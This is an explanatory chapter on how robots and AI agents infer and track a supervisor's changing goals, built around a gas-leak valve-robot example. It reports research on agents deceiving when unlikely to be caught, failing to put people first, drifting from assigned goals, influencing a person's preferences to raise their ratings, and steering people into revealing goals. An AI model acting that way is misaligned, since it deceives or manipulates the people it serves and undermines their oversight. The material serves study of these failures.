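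| GPT-4o | 80% | 70% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75% | 53% | 12% |

The agents did best when people were in immediate danger and worst when they could deceive with little risk of being caught. In the middle column, which is closest to the valve robot's problem, even the best model failed to put people first about a fifth of the time.

Models put people first much more often when asked a single question about a conflict than in longer tests. GPT-4o did so in 91% of the single-question tests but only 65% of the longer ones. On average, failures came at about the fifth step. The researchers also continued some of the self-sacrifice scenarios after the agent had secured the good outcome, and kept increasing the agent's apparent losses. GPT-5 reversed its decision in 40% of these cases with text alone and 49% with video, while Qwen3-VL-Plus did so in only 3% and 7%.

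GPT-5 helped to write the scenarios and judged the results, including its own, although its judgements matched human ones in 89 of 100 sampled cases. The scenarios also set the agent's survival or task against people, so they do not test conflicts between two things that people want, such as closing a valve and finding a worker. Newer models may behave differently. But the gap between short and long tests appeared in all eight models, so a designer should test how a robot handles conflicts over whole simulated missions, including what it does after making the right choice.

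## When the goal changes during the task

The calculations so far assumed that the supervisor's goal stays fixed throughout the task and that the robot only has to infer it. But people's goals often change while they work. Molinaro, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026), in *Goals as a Representational Layer for Human–AI Collaboration*, argue that people discover some goals only through action and reflection, and reprioritise others when new information arrives. A robot that treats everything its supervisor has done as evidence of one fixed goal will be slow to notice a change, but if it treats every unexpected command as a new goal, it will change course whenever her hand slips.

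### Four explanations for one command

Suppose the safety officer has sent ten commands that steer the robot towards the valve, and then turns it towards the locker room. There are at least four possible reasons:

- Her priorities have changed. She has just spoken to the missing man's wife, and she now gives his life more weight against the leak than she did an hour ago.
- She has learned a new fact. The roll call came up one short.
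- She has discovered something she wanted all along. The camera shows the wet patch, she realises that she minds solvent getting into the rest of the building, and the way round it passes the locker room.
- She has made a slip and pushed the joystick the wrong way.

The robot receives the same command in each case, but it should treat its old evidence differently. If the command was a slip, the robot should disregard it and keep everything it had learned before. If her priorities have changed, the ten earlier commands accurately showed what she wanted then, but they are now out of date.

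If she has learned a new fact, the old evidence about her values is still valid. Suppose finding the worker is worth 300 points to her, and a search loses 12 points because the gas leaks for six more minutes. Before the roll call, there might have been a 1% chance that someone was in the locker room, so a search was worth 3 points and she sent the robot to the valve. Afterwards the chance is 30% and a search is worth 90 points. Her command changes even though she values finding the worker as much as before. If the man then telephones from home, a robot that kept track of her values can return to the valve without another order, while one that stored only "search the locker room" would keep searching.

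A discovery also applies to the robot's earlier actions. If she minds about solvent now, she would have minded when the robot drove through a puddle ten minutes ago. The robot should no longer take her silence then as approval, and it should tell her about the puddle. Such discoveries are probably common. Molinaro and colleagues cite research in which people often left out objectives that they later recognised as important, even in strategic decisions for organisations.

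Some evidence can separate the four cases. People usually correct a slip within a command or two. A new fact often has a visible cause, such as a radio message just before the command, and a discovery tends to follow something on the camera. A change of priorities is the hardest to identify because it may have no outward cause. Her comments on the earlier commands would help. If her priorities have changed, she may still think the robot was right to head for the valve at the time, but after a discovery she would wish it had taken another route from the start.

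### Allowing for change in the calculation

In the earlier junction example, each command to the left multiplied the odds in favour of the valve by 7/3. Ten such commands raise the odds to about 4,800 to 1, a probability of 99.98%. Each command to the right divides the odds by 7/3, so she would have to send ten of them just to bring the robot's estimate back to 50%.

The usual remedy is to let the goal change between commands, a method known as filtering. If p is the current probability of the valve and c is the chance that the goal has switched since the last command, the robot first calculates:

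p′ = (1 − c) × p + c × (1 − p)

It then applies Bayes' rule to p′ as before. With c at 5%, a probability of 96.2% falls to 91.6% before each command, and another command to the left only brings it back to 96.2%. The probability therefore never rises above about 96%, however long she keeps steering left.

| Chance of change before each command | Valve, after ten commands left | Valve, after one command right | Commands right needed to reach 50% or less |
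|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.98% | 99.95% | 10 |
| 1% | 99% | 96% | 5 |
| 5% | 96% | 82% | 3 |
| 20% | 85% | 51% | 2 |

Noticing a change sooner also makes the robot more sensitive to a single mistaken command. With c at 5%, one accidental push lowers its confidence from 96% to 82%, and it needs two more commands to the left to get back above 90%. If it had to be 90% sure before doing something irreversible, it would have to hold off after every accidental push.

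If the chance of a goal change applies to each minute instead of each command, the robot's confidence also falls while it receives no commands. After ten minutes of silence, it drops from 96% to 66%. This seems right for a robot that has lost its radio link, because its last instruction becomes a worse guide the longer it is out of contact.

A fixed c is crude, since the goal is much more likely to change at some moments than at others. If the robot hears the result of the roll call, it could raise c to 30% for that one step. A single command to the right would then lower the valve's probability to 48%, while the same command in an uneventful minute would leave it at 82%. The robot can then respond quickly to a real change and still ignore most slips. But a designer has to specify which events matter, or estimate the chances of a change from recordings of exercises.

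The simple filter also discards old evidence at the same rate whatever the reason for the change. A better filter would track the supervisor's values and the facts separately, with a low chance of change for the values and a higher one for the facts. The robot could then keep the 300 points while it revised the odds that someone was in the locker room.

### Goal reasoning

Sometimes the robot is the first to detect that the goal no longer fits. Goal-driven autonomy is a method for such cases. It is part of goal reasoning, the study of agents that manage their own goals. The agent predicts what should happen as it carries out its plan, and follows four steps when the prediction fails.

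1. Notice a discrepancy. The robot has shut the valve and expects the gas readings to fall, but they keep rising.
2. Explain it. The sensor may be faulty, the valve may not have closed fully, or there may be a second leak. A spare sensor agrees with the first and the valve's position switch shows that it is closed, so a second leak is the best explanation.
3. Form a new goal, which here is to find the second leak.
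4. Choose which goal to pursue. The new goal competes with searching for the worker and with getting out before the battery runs down.

Ordinary robot software has trouble with the third step. Many robots run on behaviour trees, in which a designer arranges actions, conditions and fallback actions into branches. Rostamnia, Filippone and colleagues (2026) reviewed 31 studies of these trees in *Adaptation Needs in Robotic Systems*. They conclude that classic behaviour trees cope well with conditions written into them, but are not enough when a robot has to restructure its behaviour or reinterpret its mission while running. Extended versions overcome some of these limits, but none overcomes them all.

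Goal-driven autonomy also has limits. The robot needs to know the purpose of an order, because it can justify looking for a second leak only if it knows that closing the valve was meant to reduce the gas. If designers write the rules that turn explanations into goals, an explanation they didn't anticipate will produce no goal or a poor one. A wrong explanation is also dangerous, because a robot that mistakenly blamed the sensor would declare the job done and leave.

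The method also depends on the robot's own predictions failing. When the roll call at the gate shows that someone is missing, no reading inside the building contradicts the robot's predictions, so the robot has nothing to explain. Goal reasoning can therefore help with new facts that the robot discovers, but the supervisor still has to tell the robot about the ones she learns first.

### Dream2Assist: when a driver's intent changes

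DeCastro, Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Dreaming to Assist*, tested how fast a machine detects an unannounced change of goal. Their system, Dream2Assist, adds corrections to a driver's steering, throttle and brakes in a simulated car race. It has to infer whether the driver means to overtake the car in front or stay behind it, because the wrong kind of help would work against the driver. The researchers trained it with simulated drivers of varying skill, each of which kept the same intent for a whole run.

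The researchers then replaced the driver, at a random moment during a run, with an equally trained one who had the opposite intent. They did this 50 times in each direction. In the two cases they plotted, the system identified the intent with more than 90% accuracy before the swap. Its accuracy dropped sharply at the swap and took four to eight seconds to return to about 90%. A car at 100 km/h covers 110 to 220 metres in that time. Even so, weaker drivers did better with Dream2Assist than with a similar assistant that did not infer intent.

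This result is fairly encouraging because the assistant's training included no changes of intent. But the drivers were all simulated, and a real driver's behavior doesn't change completely the instant she decides to overtake. She might show signs of her intent earlier, or she might hesitate and be harder to read.

An assistant can also mistake a failed attempt for a change of goal. In DeCastro and colleagues' study of 48 people in a driving simulator, drivers said they had tried to overtake in 89% of the trials, but they overtook without a collision or a spin in only 70%. In about a fifth of the trials, then, drivers tried to pass and failed. An assistant that took these failures for a change of mind would have started helping the drivers stay behind.

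### Changed instructions in the field

A robot has less to guess if the supervisor can tell it about the change. In *Air-Ground Collaboration for Language-Specified Missions in Unknown Environments*, Cladera, Ravichandran and colleagues (2025) gave a drone and a wheeled robot missions in ordinary language and let the operator revise them during the mission. A language model, GPT-4o, identified the relevant kinds of object and planned a few steps at a time. A separate program rejected any step the robot could not carry out.

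In one mission, the operator had heard about construction on some roads in an office park and asked the robots to check. The ground robot drove about 760 metres in 35 minutes and received 21 updates, or one every 100 seconds. In the other mission, a 40-minute search for people, it received 19 updates. It correctly identified five people, missed one and reported one who wasn't there. The robot drove itself at least 90% of the time in both missions.

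The operator could change the instructions so often because the robot kept describing what it had found, including places with no construction activity. Most of the updates seem to have added detail or followed up on a finding. The trials therefore show that a robot can take frequent new instructions outdoors, but they show less about what happens when someone reverses an order.

The system also handled a mistaken instruction. An operator sent the ground robot to inspect a black vehicle at the end of a driveway, but the vehicle was at the beginning. In both runs, the planner detected the error and located the vehicle. Keeping the original purpose and correcting the location was the right response, because the goal had not changed and following the instruction literally would not have led the robot to the vehicle.

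Cladera and colleagues also staged a chemical spill. They gave the robots only its rough location and an instruction to triage it, so the planner had to infer that barrels and people mattered. The ground robot succeeded in five of six attempts with a map from the drone, and in all three with a complete map made from satellite images. With no map, it failed all three attempts, because understanding the goal did not help it find its way to the spill.

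The main weakness for hazardous work is that the language model ran on remote servers. On one long mission, the ground robot lost its connection and could no longer plan. A robot in a damaged plant would need a model on board, but even then it could not receive a new goal until the connection returned.

### Requests that users revise or withdraw

Language models have trouble with changing requests even when they receive every message intact. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) took problems with known answers and invented conversations that ended in the original problem. The user could reveal a detail late, revise a detail, or switch to a related task. When a detail is revealed late, the user's intent stays the same and the model learns more about it. After a revision or a switch, the model has to stop using something it was told.

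GPT 5.5 solved 99% of a set of school mathematics problems when given each problem in full. It solved 96% after two late details, 97% after two revisions, and 87.5% after two switches. With two of each, it solved 80.5%. Results on other tasks varied a lot. In software engineering, its score fell only from 86% to 80%. GPT 5.1's score fell from 72% to zero because it used up its allowance of tool calls, mostly searching through files.

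Part of the problem is that models misjudge what the user currently wants. When Tack and colleagues asked GPT 5.1 after each turn what the user wanted, it was right at least 96% of the time after revisions but only 82% of the time after two switches. Repeating the full current request at every turn helped only partly. On database questions with task switches, it raised GPT 5.5's score from 65% to 75%, still below the 80% the model scored when given the whole question at once.

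In *When Users Change Their Minds* (2026), Zhang, Cao and colleagues tested eight models on conversations in which the user replaced or withdrew many earlier details. The models got full marks on 58% to 64% of the tasks when given the final request directly, but on only 18% to 26% after the longest conversations. Length alone does not explain the drop, because the average score was 0.78 for a single message, 0.73 for long conversations in which nothing changed, and 0.47 for equally long ones in which the user kept changing things.

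Summarising the conversation barely helped, because a summary can preserve both the old request and the new one. Having a separate program list the requirements still in force worked better, raising one model's average score from 0.37 to 0.47 on a somewhat easier set of conversations. With a perfectly accurate list, the score reached 0.55. Some of the remaining gap may exist because conclusions drawn from an old request can remain after the request is gone.

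*When Users Change Their Mind* (2026), a study of agents that use websites, gives a simple example. A user asks an agent to compare walking and driving times to a university, then, after the agent has begun, says that the trip starts somewhere else. The agent must change the starting point on the map and recalculate both times before it answers. Similarly, if the safety officer says that the missing man is in the storeroom, the valve robot must recalculate its route and check whether its battery will still last. It should keep its map of the building, which is still valid. *Serving a Revisable World* (2026) recommends a similar approach for the servers that run such models. They should immediately stop the old plan from causing further actions, but reuse the work it shares with the new plan.

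### Drifting from a goal that has not changed

An agent can also stray from a goal that nobody has changed. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, call this goal drift. They had language models manage a simulated investment fund with one assigned goal, either to maximise profit or to minimise carbon emissions. The models received news stories and emails that favoured the other goal but never told them to switch. All four models drifted to some degree, although the best kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens of text.

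Newer models resist this pressure much better. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test, and every model except the old GPT-4o-mini stayed on its goal for 30 simulated quarters. But several newer models continued in the wrong direction when they were given the records of a GPT-4o-mini that had already drifted. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently in all the paper's tests. This matters for rescue work, where a second robot may take over from one that has broken down. The second robot should receive the supervisor's current goal along with the first robot's log, and give the goal more weight.

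Menon and colleagues also tested the opposite failure. They had agents pursue profit for 15 quarters, then rewrote the standing instructions to make cutting emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly did too when it could reason at length before acting. Nobody announced the change, so a person might have missed it too. Still, the result shows that an agent that holds steady under pressure may just be slow to accept any new goal, including a legitimate one.

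By late 2026, the strongest coding agents seem to keep to their goals over very long tasks. In *3D GameDev Arena* (2026), agents built browser games over several hours and around a thousand model calls. In the last quarter of the large projects, gpt-6.1-sol departed from its original plan in about 9% of its work but never from the goal. Nearly all the unplanned work still served the goal, and it had typically been approved after the agent made the plan. An evaluator who compared the agent's work with its original plan would have counted useful adaptation as drift.

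Telling adaptation from drift is harder outside a benchmark. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) reports that evaluators have no standard way to distinguish an agent that sensibly changes its priorities after new intelligence from one that has misread its orders. A drift score also counts any departure from the assigned goal as a failure, even if the goal was a bad one. In another of Menon and colleagues' tests, the agent managed an emergency room queue and was told to put insured patients first, while messages and deaths pushed it to treat the sickest first. An agent that switched to treating the sickest first would have scored badly, though many people would think the change was an improvement.

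### Whose version counts

If a person's wants really change, someone has to decide whether the agent should serve the earlier wants or the later ones. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks an AI assistant to refuse any future request she makes for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order her a burger, and the assistant cannot follow both instructions, although she was sincere each time.

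The model extends the Markov decision process by adding the person's state of mind, θ, which covers her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The transition probability becomes T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), so an action can change her state of mind as well as the world. Each θ has its own reward function, so the same action may receive different rewards under different θ. If no policy is best under every θ the person could come to have, the mathematics alone does not determine what the agent should do.

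A danger in this model is that the robot can raise the safety officer's rating by changing what she cares about. Suppose she would now give 40 points to a mission that closes the valve and abandons the search. If the robot's reports gradually led her to stop caring about the search, she would give the same mission 100. A robot that tries to maximise her final rating gains 60 points by sending those reports, although nothing in the building has improved. It has many chances to influence her because it chooses where to point the camera.

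In an example from Carroll and colleagues, an AI system can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. He objects at first, so the system loses 100 points, but once converted he awards it 100 points each time it shows him more conspiracy content. By the third step the system has a net gain. Planning only one or two steps ahead would prevent this, but not clickbait, which earns points at once and loses people's trust later. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no planning horizon removes every incentive to influence people.

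They compare eight answers to the question of whose wants should count:

| The agent serves | What this gives up |
|---|---|
| Her wants at each moment | Protection from influence: the agent may gain by making her easier to please |
| Her wants at the end | Her earlier wishes, which count for nothing, so the agent has even more to gain from influence |
| Her wants at the start | Her freedom to change her mind, since the agent may hold her to her old view |
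| The wants she would have had without the agent | Any improvement in her views that the agent could have helped with |
| Her wants at each moment, provided the agent does not affect how they develop | Most useful action, in many cases |
| Her wants now, looking one step ahead | Long-term planning, and it still permits clickbait |
| One set of wants that somebody has judged to be correct | Neutrality, because somebody has to make that judgement |
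| Every version of her, by acting only in ways that none of them would think worse than inaction | Most action, wherever the versions disagree strongly |

Serving a person's initial wants can lead the agent to change that person, even though it looks like the safest choice. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. An assistant encourages him until he becomes one, but he then finds he hates it. By his original standards, the assistant should keep him writing poetry anyway.

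Under the last answer in the table, doing nothing is often the only option that qualifies in their examples. This standard is probably less restrictive in an emergency, where doing nothing is also harmful. Whether the safety officer wants the valve closed first or the worker found first, she would prefer either plan to having the robot wait at the junction while gas leaks. The standard would therefore allow both plans, but it would not determine which one the robot should follow.

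Carroll and colleagues doubt that any single answer is right for every setting, but they point out that people help each other acceptably without one. The difficulty may also come up less often in an hour-long task than over a lifetime of using an AI assistant. If the officer changes her instructions because of the roll call or the wet patch, her later view rests on more information, and her earlier self would presumably want the robot to follow it. The exception is when the robot supplied that information. Its designer should then reward it for accurate reports, whatever the officer decides after reading them, and check the reports against sources that the robot cannot affect.

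## When to ask, when to act and when to wait

A robot that cannot tell what its supervisor now wants can ask, act on its best guess, or wait. Any of these can be a mistake, because asking takes time and the supervisor's attention, a wrong guess may do permanent damage, and waiting may let a leak continue or leave the robot blocking the only corridor.

### What a question is worth

At the wet patch, it paid to ask because half a minute's delay cost less than the risk of a wrong guess. The general rule is:

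value of a query = expected result with the answer − expected result without it − cost of asking

Suppose the supervisor says "close the feed valve" and the robot finds two. It is 80% sure which one she means. Closing the right valve earns 10 points, and closing the wrong one loses 50 because it cuts the cooling to a reactor. The expected value of acting at once is therefore 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 50 = −2 points. Each minute of leaking now subtracts 4 points. If she replies in 45 seconds, the wait subtracts 3 points and the robot ends up with 7. The value of the query is 10 − (−2) − 3 = 9 points, so the robot should ask.

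If she is on the telephone and takes five minutes to reply, the robot loses 20 points to the delay. Asking is then worth −10, and the robot should act, even though it expects a slight loss. Doing nothing would be worse, because it loses 4 points every minute and leaves the valve open. Asking and acting are equally good when the reply takes three minutes.

Confidence matters as much as delay. A right guess scores +10 and a wrong one −50, so if p is the probability that the robot's guess is right, an answer is worth 60 × (1 − p) points before subtracting the points lost to delay. A 45-second question is worth asking if the robot is less than 95% sure, and a five-minute question if it is less than 67% sure. An answer that could not change the robot's action is worth nothing, however unsure the robot is. If both valves feed the leaking pipe and both have to be closed, the robot does not need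 to find out which one she meant.

Asking can still be worthwhile when some replies are missing or wrong. If only half the robot's messages get a reply and it gives up after 45 seconds, asking is worth 0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × (−5) = 1 point, which is still better than −2. Asking is also worth 1 point if she always replies but names the right valve only 90% of the time.

Asking early avoids much of the harm caused by waiting for an answer. If the drive to the valves takes five minutes, the robot can send its question as it sets off, and no extra gas escapes if she replies during the drive. But some early questions turn out not to matter and still take up her attention.

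### Questions about imagined behaviour

*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) presents a method called ReQueST. An agent could use it to learn whether the supervisor minds solvent in the control room, which is safer than driving some in to see how she reacts. A program learns to predict what each action leads to, then uses those predictions to generate imagined runs. A person labels each step of an imagined run as good, neutral or unsafe. Several neural networks learn to predict the labels, and the agent plans with their average prediction.

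Ideally, the program would choose the run whose labels would most improve the agent's later performance. That is too hard to compute, because the program would need to work out the agent's best behaviour after every possible answer. It generates four kinds of run instead:

- Runs on which the networks disagree most.
- Runs with the highest predicted reward, which expose bad behaviour that the networks mistake for good.
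- Runs with the lowest predicted reward, which let the person check what the networks consider dangerous.
- Runs that differ most from anything the person has labelled.

For each kind, the program looks for the run τ that maximises J(τ) + λ log p(τ). J measures how well the run fits the description above, and p is the probability the program assigns to that run. A large λ keeps the runs realistic, while a small one allows strange but informative ones.

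The main safety test was a navigation task on a square with a goal and a trap. In training, the agent started in the corner near the goal and rarely came near the trap. In the test, it started in the opposite corner, with the trap in its way. Agents trained only on real runs had not learned about the trap and failed 75% of the time. ReQueST identified every unsafe position, and its agent never entered one. Early in training, the networks wrongly predicted that moving past the goal into the far corner would earn more reward than reaching the goal. The simulated user saw an imagined run into that corner and labelled the corner neutral, which corrected the error before any agent acted on it.

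The agent sometimes avoided the trap without finishing the task. In the results plotted in *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (Leike and Reddy, 2019), it reached the goal in roughly 60% to 80% of runs.

The navigation test, which the researchers call a sanity check, also favoured the method because they supplied the rules of motion and let the program ask about any position on the square, including ones the agent could not have reached in a single step. When the agent started in the same place in training and testing, ReQueST did no better than learning from real runs, and sometimes did worse. In a harder car-racing game, it beat the alternatives, and the lowest-reward runs helped most because the car seldom left the road without them. All the users in these tests were simulated.

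A program that learns to make predictions by driving at random may also enter unsafe states before it asks its first question. Reddy and colleagues suggest learning from safe demonstrations or records of past failures instead. The valve robot would need records of how its tracks had spread liquids before. It could then show the supervisor a short animation of solvent reaching the control room and ask whether she would accept that, without spreading any.

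### Requirements that seemed unavoidable

Tulli and colleagues offer a way for an agent to ask about requirements that a user left out because they seemed guaranteed. In their example, a tourist asks for a route to a museum. She doesn't know about the metro, so she expects to cross the river and pass through the city centre, which she wants to see. The agent sends her by metro, and she misses both.

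Tulli and colleagues call a place a bottleneck if every route to the goal passes through it. Their program lists the bottlenecks in every picture of the world that the user might have, then looks for a plan that visits them all. If it finds one, it asks nothing. Otherwise, it first asks about the bottlenecks it cannot reach. In the plant, the robot might say, "I can't get past the locker room. Did you need me to?" If the supervisor says yes, no plan can give her everything she wants, and the questions stop. If she says no, the robot crosses the locker room off the list. It could not have settled on a plan without that answer, so asking this question first never adds to the total. After these questions, the program asks about places that it can reach separately but not in one trip. They prove that this order minimises the expected number of questions.

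In mazes with 64 positions, the program needed 3.2 questions on average, compared with 11.6 for one that asked about every bottleneck. In a layout of four rooms, both needed 3.2. The researchers also showed 54 people two robots, one of which asked a single question while the other asked 5 or 22, depending on the task. About 69% said they would buy the one that asked fewer questions.

The method assumes that asking a question is far worse than taking a detour, which is often false in an emergency. Suppose the supervisor believes that the only way to the valve goes past the locker room, while the robot knows a shorter tunnel. If the robot can still get past the locker room, it will go that way without asking. If that adds four minutes, the escaping gas causes a 16-point loss that a 3-point question might have prevented. Preparation was also slow, taking about five minutes for the 64-position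 mazes, so a robot would have to do it before going in.

### When several actions look plausible

The calculation for the two valves needs an accurate probability. If a language model reports 97% confidence but is right only 80% of the time, the robot would skip the 45-second question, expecting to gain about 8 points when it would actually lose 2 on average.

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that checks a model against past cases whose right answers the designer knows. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, use it in a system called KnowNo. A language model proposes four next steps, the system adds "an option not listed here", and the model gives each of the five a probability. The robot keeps every option above a threshold set using the past cases. It acts if one option is left and asks a person to choose if there are several.

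To set the threshold, the designer chooses an acceptable error rate ε, collects N past cases, and scores each one as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right option. The program sorts the scores from smallest to largest and takes the score q in position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. The robot then keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − q.

With 19 cases and an error rate of 10%, the program takes the 18th score (20 × 0.9 = 18). If that score is 0.85, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 15%. If three valves have probabilities of 62%, 30% and 8%, it keeps two and asks, but if they have 90%, 7% and 3%, it keeps one and acts.

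If new cases come from the same source as the old ones, the robot will keep the right option at least 90% of the time. This holds even if the model is overconfident, but the robot then asks for help more often. In a kitchen task, KnowNo asked for help in 67% of cases with one language model and 86% with an older one.

Ren and colleagues also had a robot arm sort toy food according to a person's tastes, with a target success rate of 75%. It succeeded in 74% of trials, compared with 38% when it never asked questions. But it asked at 58% of steps, and at least once in 92% of trials. It needed fewer questions than a simpler method did, but still far too many for a robot with a poor radio link. With a newer language model, the robot would probably ask less often.

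KnowNo assumes that the robot can carry out whatever plan the person picks. In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) drop that assumption. Their robot generates ten possible movements, predicts the result of each and describes it in words. A model that reads text and images then judges which results fit the instruction, with "none of the above" as an extra option. If one result passes the threshold, the robot acts. If several do, it asks the person a question. If only "none of the above" does, it asks the person to take over the controls and learns from the correction.

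They measured the share of steps that needed a person, and counted each question as one step:

| Task | Act, ask or learn | Person watches and steps in | Robot calls when its networks disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a cup in a bin | 6% | 10% | 16% |
| Fit a block into a hole | 5% | 6% | 26% |
| Fit a nut on a peg (simulated) | 5.8% | 20% | 27% |

These results are good, partly because the scoring counts a question that takes someone half a minute to think about the same as a single step at the controls. The separation is still useful for a supervisor at the gate, who can answer "left or right?" over a weak link but may be unable to drive.

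Conformal guarantees depend on exchangeability, the assumption that swapping old and new cases would not change the statistics. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that this assumption is less plausible when an agent takes many steps in a row. Both robot systems address this by calibrating on whole tasks instead of single steps. But the guarantee is weakest in emergencies, when a supervisor would most want it, because calibration on routine valve closures provides little evidence of how a robot will perform in a plant that has just exploded.

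The error rate also doesn't reflect how much harm a mistake would do. A robot that closed the right valve 85% of the time would average only 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 50 = 1 point. The designer should demand a much lower error rate for valves than for doors, and he still needs the earlier calculation to decide how long the robot should wait for a reply.

### Situations that reveal the goal

A robot can also learn the supervisor's goal by moving to a place where her next command will help reveal it. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2026) calls such places critical decision points. To find them, the robot predicts what a person would do next under each possible goal and adds up the differences between every pair of predictions. In the straight corridor, the supervisor pushes the joystick forward whether she wants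 the valve or the locker room, so the difference is zero and her commands don't help the robot tell the two goals apart. At the junction, she steers left 70% of the time for one goal and 30% for the other, a difference of 0.4, so even one command gives the robot some evidence of her goal.

In one test, a person and a robot took turns to make one of 30 dishes in a simulated kitchen, and only the person knew which. The robot preferred steps that suited many dishes, such as fetching a spoon. As those ran out, the person had to take more specific steps, which revealed the dish. A dish normally took 18.7 steps. The pair needed 0.7 extra steps with this method and between 7 and 11 with three other methods. In two trials with a real robot arm, the pair needed one and three extra steps with this method and seven to ten with the others, but one of the researchers played the robot's partner.

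The robot gets this information by influencing someone who may not realise it, which looks like manipulation. This seems harmless in the kitchen, where the person still makes the dish she wanted, but in the plant it could push the supervisor into choosing too soon. If the robot hurries to the junction before the roll call is complete, she will send it to the valve, and it may treat her choice as settled. Because the method assumes that her goal stays the same during the task, the robot cannot detect that it has changed her goal. The method also does not depend on the person's cooperation. Ghose and colleagues used it in a game of hide-and-seek, where the robot worked out the strategy of someone trying to escape it.

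A reasonable limit would be for the robot to steer only through steps that help anyway, and to say that it is doing so. For example, it could drive to the junction and announce, "Left is the valve, right is the locker room." If the supervisor is free to talk, asking her directly is usually better. Steering is more useful when she is busy and can respond only by pushing the joystick.

### When it is safe to stop

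Many machines stop when they are unsure. This is a good rule for a robot vacuum cleaner or an arm in a locked cage, because nothing gets worse while they stand still. But a hovering drone or a waiting Moon rover runs down its battery, and a robot that halts in a doorway can trap whoever is behind it. A designer therefore needs to choose a fallback for each kind of place. The robot in the doorway, for example, should back into a side room and wait there.

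A robot has less need to stop when it can undo its actions. Suppose closing the wrong valve did no damage, and the robot could notice the mistake, reopen it and close the other for a total loss of 5 points. Trying the likelier valve would then be worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (10 − 5) = 9 points, compared with 7 for asking, even though the robot would be no surer of what the supervisor meant.

If an action cannot be undone, the robot can look for another that keeps its choices open, such as driving to the fire door that serves both goals. But a robot that only tries to keep its choices open will delay needlessly. When Ghose and colleagues told their kitchen robot to consider only how many dishes a step suited, it kept avoiding the specific steps that the dish needed and wasted turns. Keeping an option open is worth the delay only while the robot expects to learn something that will help it choose,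 and only until low battery or the gas leaves it no choice.

### The San Francisco power cut

A rule that makes sense for one machine can fail when hundreds follow it at once. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo programs its driverless taxis there to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes sends a remote assistant a request to confirm that it may go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a surge of requests caused a backlog. The company had introduced these checks as a precaution when it had fewer cars, and they had worked in smaller power cuts.

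In a filing to the state regulator, Waymo (2026) reported that some signals were dark by noon and that its cars coped for hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above normal and replies slowed, so some cars waited at intersections and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars drove in the affected area and logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Not all of these stops were related to dark signals, and in over 96% of them the car eventually drove on by itself.

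SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that people had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand, and that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters at two fires, including the one at the substation. Waymo told the regulator that its stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). City dispatchers called the company's overloaded emergency line 31 times, and one caller waited 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

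For a single car, asking was sensible, because a reply usually came quickly and a collision could kill someone. But the wait for a reply depends on how many other cars are asking. The Voice of San Francisco reports that Waymo has about 70 remote assistants. Suppose, for simplicity, that there are ten and each needs 30 seconds per request, so together they answer 20 a minute. If 18 requests arrive each minute, the cars barely wait. If 25 arrive, the queue grows by five a minute, and after half an hour 150 cars are waiting and the newest will wait seven and a half minutes. One unnecessary question delays every car behind it by three seconds, or seven and a half minutes in total across 150 cars, so a car that counts only its own delay will ask too often.

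The requests also had a common cause. A company that expected its cars to need help a few at a time, for unrelated reasons, would hire far too few assistants for a day when a single event made them all need it. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the problem looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software.

When many requests have the same cause, staff can answer them together. Waymo says it can now mark an area as blacked out, which gives every car there the missing context and reduces the number of requests. An alert also warns staff when questions about dark signals suddenly increase. These changes seem better than just hiring more assistants, because one person's decision can now settle hundreds of questions. They may not solve everything, though. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society pointed out that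 some of the taxis were blocking each other, so staff might have to free them in a particular order, which is difficult if the system handles each car separately.

A supervisor with four robots in a damaged plant could face the same problem on a smaller scale. If all four come across the same liquid, she should get one question instead of four, and her answer should go to every robot. If their questions differ, the most valuable one should come first. Each robot should also move out of the way before it asks, so that a slow reply does much less harm.

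### Lost contact

The power cut also knocked out mobile phone networks. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warns that hundreds of robotaxis could freeze in an earthquake, flood or fire if they lost contact with their remote staff. Adding more staff does not help a machine that cannot reach them, so people have to settle some questions before sending it in.

Suppose there is a 30% chance that the radio link will be down when the robot reaches the two valves. If the robot waits until then to ask its question, its expected score is 0.7 × 7 + 0.3 × (−2) = 4.3 points, compared with 7 if it asks at the gate. The less reliable the link, the more questions the robot should ask beforehand, including some about situations that may never come up.

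If the link drops anyway, the robot has to decide how long to wait for it. An answer would improve its result by 12 points, from −2 to 10, but each minute of waiting loses 4 points to the leak. Waiting another minute is therefore worthwhile only if the chance that the link returns in that minute is more than one in three. That may be true of brief interference, but not if a concrete ceiling has just come down between the robot and the gate. If there is also a 5% chance each minute that the supervisor has switched to the other valve, three minutes of silence lower the value of the robot's guess from −2 to about −7, in addition to the 12 points lost to the leak.

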